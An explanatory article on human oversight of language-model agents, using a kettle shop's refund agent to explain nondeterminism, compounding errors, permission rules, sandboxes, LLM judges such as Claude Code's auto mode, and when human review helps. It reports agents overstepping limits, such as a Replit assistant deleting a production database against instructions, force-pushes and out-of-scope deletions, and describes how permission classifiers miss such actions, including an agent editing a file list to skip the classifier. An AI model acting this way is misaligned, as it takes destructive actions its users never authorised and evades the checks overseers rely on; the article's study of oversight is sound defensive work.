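# Human Oversight of Language-Model Components in Software Systems

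## Language-model components and the points where a person can check them

A language-model component is the part of a program whose output comes from a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Human oversight of the component means that a person limits, watches, approves or corrects what it does. ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and companies now build these models into ordinary software to sort mail, draft documents, write code and issue payments. The models make mistakes, and many of the systems that use them depend on a person to catch those mistakes.

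In an online shop's customer-service system, for example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. Ordinary code puts the message and the shop's refund policy into a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The model outputs a request for the order record, which ordinary code fetches from the database and adds to the prompt. The model then produces a draft reply and, if the case seems to qualify, an instruction to refund $45, which ordinary code passes to the payment service. The model produces only text, and a person or an automatic check can step in where the surrounding program turns some of that text into actions. This component also counts as an agent because it chooses and carries out actions over several steps, unlike a component that only sorts messages into "refund" and "other".

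### Why it does not behave like ordinary code

A hand-written refund rule (refund the price if the item is damaged and the order is less than 30 days old) would give the same result for the same order every time, and anyone who doubted the result could read the line of code responsible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts coding agents with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions by fixed rules. Coding agents infer what the user meant where the instructions leave it open, and they work in an environment that changes as they act. Both are also true of the refund agent. A customer who writes "please sort this out" may want money, a new lid or an apology, and the model has to choose. If a run stops halfway and the program restarts it, the agent may already have sent the $45.

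Chance also affects the output directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the next token in a decision about the refund will be either "approve" or "decline", and "approve" scores one point higher. The program approves the refund 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and the figure approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Engineers who want repeatable behaviour therefore set the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the highest-scoring token.

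Even at temperature zero, the output can vary. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this result as a warning to anyone measuring those values. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the last digits of the arithmetic, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the lab used routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. Settings that enforce this consistency reduce a server's throughput by roughly 33%, according to *GYROval*, and hosted services do not currently guarantee it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that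 some reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, do not accept a temperature of zero.

Variation between runs does no harm when it only changes the wording of an apology for a cracked lid, but it matters when one run grants a refund and the next refuses it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation on two small, older models. With exact repeats at temperature zero, about 24% of runs on gpt-4o-mini and 9% on llama3.1-8b gave distinct outputs, though the outputs shared most of their words. *M-GATE* attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of graphics chip and batch sizes, and found the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and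 significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Clear refund cases should therefore come out the same way nearly every time, and those that flip should mostly be borderline cases, which a careful shop would want a person to see anyway. This is less reassuring for long outputs, because every extra token is another chance to diverge.

Wording has a larger effect. When *Quantifying non deterministic drift* altered the inputs while keeping the temperature at zero, the share of distinct outputs rose to 57% and 27%. Some of that is expected, because a different question may deserve a different answer. It is more worrying when an agent becomes less accurate even though the meaning hasn't changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by dividing an agent's accuracy on rephrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals. An agent that handles "cancel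 my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" scores badly, as it should, since customers will write both. They run the same kind of test on the agent's surroundings, for instance by reordering the fields in a database record or changing the date format.

The shop probably rents its model from a provider, and providers replace their models every few months. A newer model is usually better on average but can still be worse at the one thing a given program needs. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis documented two such cases in autumn 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points over its predecessor on the firm's general index but lost 14 on a test of answering questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered more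 factual questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but also guessed more often when it did not know. Both companies announced these releases under new names, but a program that always calls the provider's newest model would have switched without any change to its own code. The people using the program may not know which model they have. One developer told Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, that another team had set up the agent and probably picked the model, leaving the developer with "the end-user impact".

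Finally, a model's errors look like correct answers. Ordinary code often crashes or prints an error message when it fails, but a model that has the return window wrong produces a polite, grammatical paragraph about a 60-day policy that doesn't exist. A developer in the same interviews estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and added that the agent "is very confident, so you don't get to know".

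### What repetition does to small error rates

Suppose the refund agent needs twenty steps to resolve a complicated complaint and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or about one error in 2,000 steps. The chance of an error also grows when an agent repeats a whole task. An agent that handles a cracked-lid complaint correctly 90% of the time will get eight in a row right only about 43% of the time (0.9 to the power 8).

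Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. A misread order number at step three spoils everything after it, while some agents notice a failed step and try again. If a check at each step catches and repairs half of the errors, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chance of getting all twenty steps right rises from 82% to 90%.

A supervisor also needs to know whether an agent's errors fall in the same places each time. Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of attempts, but the first always fails on the same tenth of tasks, say those involving gift cards, while the second fails on every kind of task one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents with a consistency score. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1) squared from its success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, because each of its tasks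 has a p of either 0 or 1. The second scores 0.8 squared, or 0.64, because each of its tasks has a p of 0.9. A shop can send every gift-card case to its staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but no such simple rule will catch the second agent's failures.

### How reliable the models are in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, it measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, so high accuracy evidently does not ensure that a model will decline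 when it lacks the answer.

Out of 100 questions, the Gemini model Carbon gets 58 right. It guesses wrong on about 11% of the other 42, or roughly five, and declines the remaining 37. Argon, the other Gemini model, gets 48 right and about two wrong, and declines 50. Carbon is more useful but also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. These are hard general-knowledge questions, and a refund agent with the order record in its prompt has an easier job. The guessing rates apply when the record does not contain the answer, and some of the most capable models then guess more often than not.

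The best recent figures on agents come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own staff's use of coding agents in research. The report estimates how often agents finish a task with no human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered even more than the length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems and on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

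OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise could come from better delegation rather than better agents. An unaided success rate also leaves out tasks that an agent finishes after a person intervenes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's data up to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention.

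Accuracy has risen quickly, but consistency has improved more slowly. Rabanser and colleagues scored 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of releases had brought only small gains in reliability, with all the main providers at about the same level. They published in February 2026, before the models named above were released, so the gap between accuracy and consistency may have narrowed since.

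### Why put a person there at all

The case for oversight starts from three premises: errors will occur, as the figures above show; some of them are hard or impossible to undo; and a person may have information that the model lacks.

Rabanser and colleagues collect several well-known incidents of the second kind. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues treat the risk from such failures as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They deliberately leave this risk out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise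 score very well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers. In the shop, a refund can likewise go to the wrong order even when the reply is flawless.

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers support the third premise. Developers bring unwritten requirements to a task, such as security and ease of maintenance, and agents miss them. One developer described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent hard-coded that route, where an experienced programmer would have added a setting for how long to stop. The shop's clerk also has unwritten knowledge. If she has heard that the warehouse dropped a pallet of kettles on Tuesday, she will see twelve complaints about cracked lids as one event, while the agent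 handles each complaint separately.

The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that the person will notice the error in time, and often enough to justify the effort. This premise is the doubtful one. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. If roughly 3% of the shop's refunds are wrong and each wrong one costs $45, a clerk who checked every refund and caught every error would save the shop an average of $1.35 per refund. That would pay for about four minutes of work at $20 an hour, or two minutes if she caught only half the errors. If she approved everything without looking, the shop would get nothing for her wages and might relax its other checks because it was relying on hers. When a mistake could delete a database,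 a human check can be worth paying for even if it catches few errors.

### Four points at which a person can act

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 experienced developers how they keep control of coding agents, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work. A person can set limits beforehand, plan the task with the agent, watch it work, or review the result afterwards.

Developers set some limits before an agent starts any particular task. They write standing instructions about a project, restrict how much the agent may do by itself, and list things it must never delete. The shop's equivalents would be a $50 cap on automatic refunds and no access to customers' card numbers. These limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but they guard only against failures that somebody has imagined or already experienced. Even with these limits, several of the developers felt they had little real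 control, and some had never changed the default settings.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent settle the approach before the agent carries it out. Developers ask the agent to draft a plan, then question the plan and divide the work into pieces small enough to test one by one. Some write the few crucial lines themselves and let the agent fill in the rest. They do this largely to reduce reviewing and repair later. It is hard to know how much detail to give, because an agent can still go wrong on an instruction that any colleague would understand. A single refund is too small to need a plan, but a job like "contact everyone who bought this kettle" would need one.

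Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning as it ran, and the others only skimmed it. They relied instead on crude signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and quick. One developer who tried to correct an agent that had gone off course could not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

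The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. Their review ranged from reading and approving every line, in code that other systems depend on, to letting the agent "run wild" on a throwaway prototype. Review takes a lot of work because each correction may change things elsewhere, so the reviewer has to read the whole result again. By reviewing yesterday's refunds, the shop can recover some money and will see where the limits need tightening, but it cannot take back a reply that a customer has already read.

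The fourfold division partly reflects the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after a run, and the interviewers themselves say it is best seen as an organising device. Twelve of the 17 people they interviewed also worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did. But a later study of a broader group found much the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, mostly in Sweden, Brazil and China, and surveyed 115 more. These practitioners also set limits in advance, followed the work as it ran and reviewed it afterwards. They adjusted the effort to their trust in the agent, the time they had and what an action could break.

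### In the loop and on the loop

Checkpoints also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, an output or action takes effect only after someone approves it. The $45 refund sits in a queue until a clerk clicks "approve", so the customer waits if the clerk is away. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. The agent issues refunds immediately, and a supervisor who sees a mistake can press a stop button, but mistakes made while the supervisor is away go through.

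In practice, the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop is less clear. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they work with agents. In a pilot, they used a scale of five user roles, ordered from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The last two roughly correspond to being in the loop and on the loop. Pilot participants found the options hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. Answers on that scale varied much more between developers than between kinds of task, so how much freedom an agent gets may depend more on who is using it than on what could go wrong.

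The shop can choose the level of oversight for each action. It might let the agent look up orders freely, put a supervisor on the loop for replies and small refunds, and require a clerk's approval for refunds above $50. A supervisor on the loop is useful only if she can stop an action before it takes effect or reverse it later. If she sees a refund after the money has left, she can only prevent the next one. Holding each payment for an hour would give her time to stop it.

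## Automatic guardrails around the component

Guardrails are automatic checks and limits around a component. They apply to every output even when nobody is watching, whereas holding a refund for an hour helps only if somebody looks at it during that hour. Guardrails also determine how much is left for a person to check. In the shop, ordinary code first tests the format and values of the agent's output, then applies fixed permission rules. A restricted environment limits what the agent's actions can reach, and a second model may judge whether an action is appropriate. The code and the restricted environment give firm guarantees, but only about narrow matters. The second model can consider almost anything, but its judgments may be wrong.

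### Format and value checks

The payment service needs an order number and an amount, so a format check tests whether the model's text contains both in the required form. The program can also prevent badly formed output by ruling out, at each position, every token that would break the format and drawing from the rest. A value check then compares the fields with the shop's records. It can confirm that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the refund does not exceed the $45 she paid, but not whether the lid was cracked or, if she bought two kettles, which one she meant.

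Blocking unreadable outputs can make a model look safer than it is, and making outputs readable does not ensure that they are correct. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose job was to permit or refuse actions such as refunds. A program blocked an action whenever it could not read the model's verdict. When a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was asked for a detailed verdict without an enforced format, none of 80 forbidden actions went through. But the model had refused only 22 of them, and the program had blocked the other 58 because the verdicts were unreadable. Unreadable verdicts also blocked legitimate work, and only 10 of 80 permitted actions went through. Enforcing the format raised that number to 71. In repeated runs at a higher temperature, every verdict was readable, but the model let through as many as six of the 80 forbidden actions.

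### Fixed permission rules

A permission rule states which actions a component may take and under what conditions. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, a user named "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500. A developer writes the rule in English and checks a tool's translation of it into Cedar, a language for such rules. AWS describes software outside the model that compares each of the agent's requests with the rules before the agent can use a tool. The same request always gets the same result, and customers cannot raise the limit through what they write.

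The rule doesn't check the reason for a payment. It allows a $45 refund for an undamaged kettle and, unless another rule caps the daily total, a hundred mistaken $45 refunds in one afternoon, $4,500 in all. Someone also has to choose the rules well. Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that rules set by people without a software background stopped less overreach than approving each action did.

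### Isolation in a restricted environment

Rules that inspect an agent's commands are less useful when the agent writes its own programs, because a harmless-looking command can start a script that does something else. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what commands and scripts can do when they run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The operating system lets the agent change files only in its current working directory and reach the internet only through a proxy, an intermediate server that controls its connections. These limits also apply to every script and program the agent starts. If the agent tries to reach something outside these limits, Claude Code notifies the user, who can decide whether to allow it.

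The shop could run its refund agent in a sandbox that connects only to the order database and the payment service. The agent then could not upload the customer list to a public website by mistake. It could still refund the wrong order, because it needs access to the payment service to issue refunds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers such fixed limits to relying solely on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards, but had to revise its designs after failures over permitted network routes.

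Much of a coding agent's work fits inside a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user with a request for approval.

### A second model as judge

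OpenAI passes those 720 requests to a second model, a reviewer called Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A model in this role can handle cases that no fixed rule anticipates. For example, it can stop a refund that meets every formal condition if the customer has written "keep the money, just send me a new lid". Trębacz and colleagues report a catch rate of 90.3% on synthetic cases of overreach, but acknowledge that the design loses the predictability of fixed rules. According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges only requests to cross a boundary, so it never examines a mistake made inside the sandbox.

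A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it is given. Jing and colleagues presented judges with the same action under different permissions, such as a refund that might be acceptable while an employee's delegated authority is active but forbidden after the shop revokes it. When the prompt contained both the policy and the evidence, two of the eight judges, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, got all 160 cases right. *Same Action, Different Justification* withheld such evidence and gave its judges only the tool, the target and the parameters. Those judges could separate permitted from forbidden actions when the user's intent was visible, but almost never when the difference was how much authority someone had delegated. A refund's order number and amount are the same before and after the shop revokes the employee's authority.

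### How auto mode works

Anthropic released the first version of auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. This version combines fixed rules with a judge, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its design and tests. Anthropic designed it in response to incidents in which an agent went too far while trying to help. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. In another, it tried to alter the structure of a live database.

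Auto mode sorts every proposed action into one of three tiers. The first contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user's settings already allow. These run immediately, although auto mode suspends any settings known to let the agent run arbitrary code. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without a check because developers normally keep a history of changes and can reverse an edit. Everything else, including system commands and web requests, falls into the third tier and goes to a classifier. In the first version, the classifier was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written policy in its prompt.

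The classifier first acts as a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. When the filter flags an action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Reasoning takes time and money, so Anthropic uses it only for flagged actions.

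The policy lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data elsewhere, along with a few exceptions. Under its rules for interpreting the user's wishes, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than an order.

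The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the tool output mainly to defend against deliberate attacks. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up. Anthropic found that including the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at judging overreach. Removing the user's messages lowered the miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

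When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and return control to the user. If no user is present, the run ends. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, none of this happens, and the user may never learn of it.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions that had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

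| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reconsiders only what the filter has flagged, so it can lift blocks but never add any. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it may also increase misses. Among 10,000 harmless calls, false alarms fall from 850 to 40, so the user has to step in less often. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 calls on average with both stages, compared with about 235 with the filter alone.

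Whether the second stage is worth the extra misses depends on how common overreach is and how much damage it does. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions overreach. On average, the filter alone would miss 0.7 of them, and both stages together would miss 1.7. The user would see about 810 fewer false alarms, but one more overreaching action would get through. That trade is good if the miss takes an hour to repair, but terrible if it destroys a live database. A block would also be stronger evidence of overreach, since about one in six blocks would be justified instead of one in a hundred.

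Designers can instead have the second judge review what the first has approved, which reduces misses but raises false alarms. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests with formal access rules. Qwen3.5-9B alone approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests. Adding the larger Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 of those errors and refused only eight more legitimate requests. But a second check adds little when the first already catches nearly everything. Qwen3.5-27B alone made a single wrong approval, and adding gpt-oss-safeguard removed that error but refused 171 more legitimate requests.

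The 17% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate, by Wilson's method, is roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but they are invented cases of one kind of harm.

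The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

### Inferring what the user has authorised

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier allowed it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as general permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct this, but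 found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Explicit requests are easier to judge. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the user's own message had asked for that call. Judging is harder when the user's words may or may not cover the action. If the shop's manager writes "deal with the kettle complaints", she has certainly authorised replies to the twelve customers, but she may or may not have authorised twelve refunds. A classifier cannot determine this from her message, even if it can reliably identify a refund.

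Independent tests have focused on requests of this kind. In April, for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks. For example, they asked it to cancel "the stale jobs" on a computing cluster where only some of the jobs belonged to the user. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 that went beyond the permitted targets, 115 went through, a miss rate of 81%.

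Two problems contributed to that figure. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the list of files directly, and auto mode treated this as routine coding. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that such edits still skipped the classifier in an October version. The classifier also did badly on the actions it judged, missing 70.3% of those out of scope and blocking 31.9% of those in scope. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work.

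In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so these numbers can't be used to rank the products. In repeated verdicts on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

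Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only that user's files, but the request never mentions ownership. These unstated rules probably also inflate the miss rates in the April test, which used the same tasks. The checkers are still partly at fault, because a careful assistant would ask before deleting a colleague's files, and Anthropic's own policy treats unclear permission as no permission. However, applying that policy strictly would also block much legitimate work.

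More capable models did not solve the problem. Replacing Codex's checker with a stronger model raised its misses from 77 to 82 of 84. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because it refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

Stating the limits of the task worked much better. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence specifying whose files or jobs the agent could touch and in which part of the system, both misses and false alarms became less frequent on the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. Codex's misses fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. Changing the threshold, by contrast, reduces one kind of error only by increasing the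 other. Tool output also helped, but only once the limits were explicit. In a test that used the same procedure for several models, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the tool output cut them to 2%.

Codex's checker still made errors. It rates authorisation and risk separately, and it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. The reasons it gave were mostly that the action was small in scale or easy to reverse. When Anthropic's classifier erred, by contrast, it had typically detected the danger but misjudged the consent.

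The agents also overstep less when their instructions state their limits. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents with incomplete instructions crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed only the statement of permitted scope from otherwise identical tasks, and Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0% to 17.1%. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks 384 times with the full statement, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. However, their statements came from the answer key and were complete and correct. The kettle shop's manager would have to write hers before knowing which complaints will arrive. Nobody has measured how well these checkers work when the stated limits are incomplete or wrong.

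Anthropic had already made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers in August, three months before that study. In its own earlier trial, the classifier had blocked many more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two changes that reduce the classifier's guesswork. The classifier now receives a list of unsaved changes before it judges a command that could discard them. It should also never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. It still has to recognise these actions, but it no longer has to infer what the user meant. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

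## When adding a human reviewer improves the result

A person who reviews an agent's work may catch mistakes that every guardrail missed, but she may also overrule the agent when it was right. Whether her review reduces errors depends on how often she does each and how often the agent is wrong.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Let e be the component's error rate, s the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she spoils by changing them into wrong ones. After her review, the errors consist of those she failed to correct, e(1 − s), and those she introduced, (1 − e)f. The new error rate is therefore

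e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f.

This is lower than e only if e·s exceeds (1 − e)·f, in other words if she corrects more outputs than she spoils.

Suppose the kettle shop's clerk reviews 1,000 of the agent's refund decisions, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, she corrects 30 of its 50 errors and adds about 10 new ones, so the total falls from 50 to about 30. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, she corrects 6 of its 10 errors but still adds about 10, so the total rises from 10 to about 14.

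| Agent's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 9 | 49 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 3% | 30 | 18 | 9.7 | 21.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 10.4 |

She breaks even when e equals f/(s + f), which here is about 1.6%.

Both s and f describe what finally happens to an output, so they differ from the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. For example, a clerk who notices a wrong refund may replace it with another wrong amount. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, multiply the chance that a worker detects an error by the chance that she then does the task correctly. A clerk who detects 80% of errors and gets 75% of those cases right therefore has an s of 60%. Their model has no f, and neither does the one in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse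 Paradox* (2026), where the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it. In such models, review can never add errors, though it may not be worth doing.

A high catch rate alone is poor evidence that a reviewer helps. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of a model's answers. Self-review, in which the model checked its own answers, detected more errors than any other arrangement but did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, against 6.6 for self-review. False alarms do not always cause damage, however. In self-review, the model rejected 18 (35%) of its correct answers, but on revision it changed only three, all for the worse, and returned the other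 15 unaltered.

Human reviewers raise false alarms too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the verdicts of an AI judge of teaching videos, and objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. If every objection had reversed the verdict, their review would have improved accuracy only if the judge was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

### Why a reviewer can become a net loss as the component improves

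Rearranging the condition for a useful review gives s/f > (1 − e)/e. When the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. This threshold rises to 99 times at an error rate of 1% and 999 times at 0.1%. The clerk in the example is 60 times as likely, which is well above the threshold for the first agent but below it for the others.

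Her rates would probably change, though. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how organisations can govern AI output, notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, so s may fall as the agent improves. But f may fall too, because a clerk who has learned to trust the agent will overrule it less. If she corrected 30% of the errors and spoiled 0.2% of the right decisions, reviewing 1,000 decisions would reduce the better agent's errors from 10 to about 9, a small improvement that would hardly justify the work.

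A better agent can make the final result worse if people overestimate it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI improves the joint result. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range the result gets worse as the AI gets better. Suppose the shop's agent improves from a 5% to a 3% error rate, but the clerk checks less carefully and corrects 20% of its errors instead of 60%. Uncorrected errors then rise from 20 to 24 per 1,000 decisions. If the worker underrates the AI instead, the joint result still improves, but more slowly.

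Paying people to stay alert also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose that checking a decision properly costs the clerk 50 cents' worth of effort, and that the shop pays her a bonus for each decision that turns out right. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and she never changes a right decision to a wrong one, careful checking raises the chance of a right decision by three percentage points (0.05 × 0.6). The bonus must then be about $17 to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be about $83, even though each decision concerns a refund of only $45. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort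 grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. A shop could instead reward the checking directly, for example by hiding known errors among the decisions and paying the clerk for finding them.

Better components also tend to produce more output that someone has to handle. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by 50%.

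### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally, but some errors cost a business more than others. If W is the cost of a wrong output that gets through and R is the cost of a right output that the reviewer spoils, review saves money when e·s·W exceeds (1 − e)·f·R plus the cost of the reviewer's time. Review can therefore save money even when it increases the number of errors, or lose money even when it reduces them.

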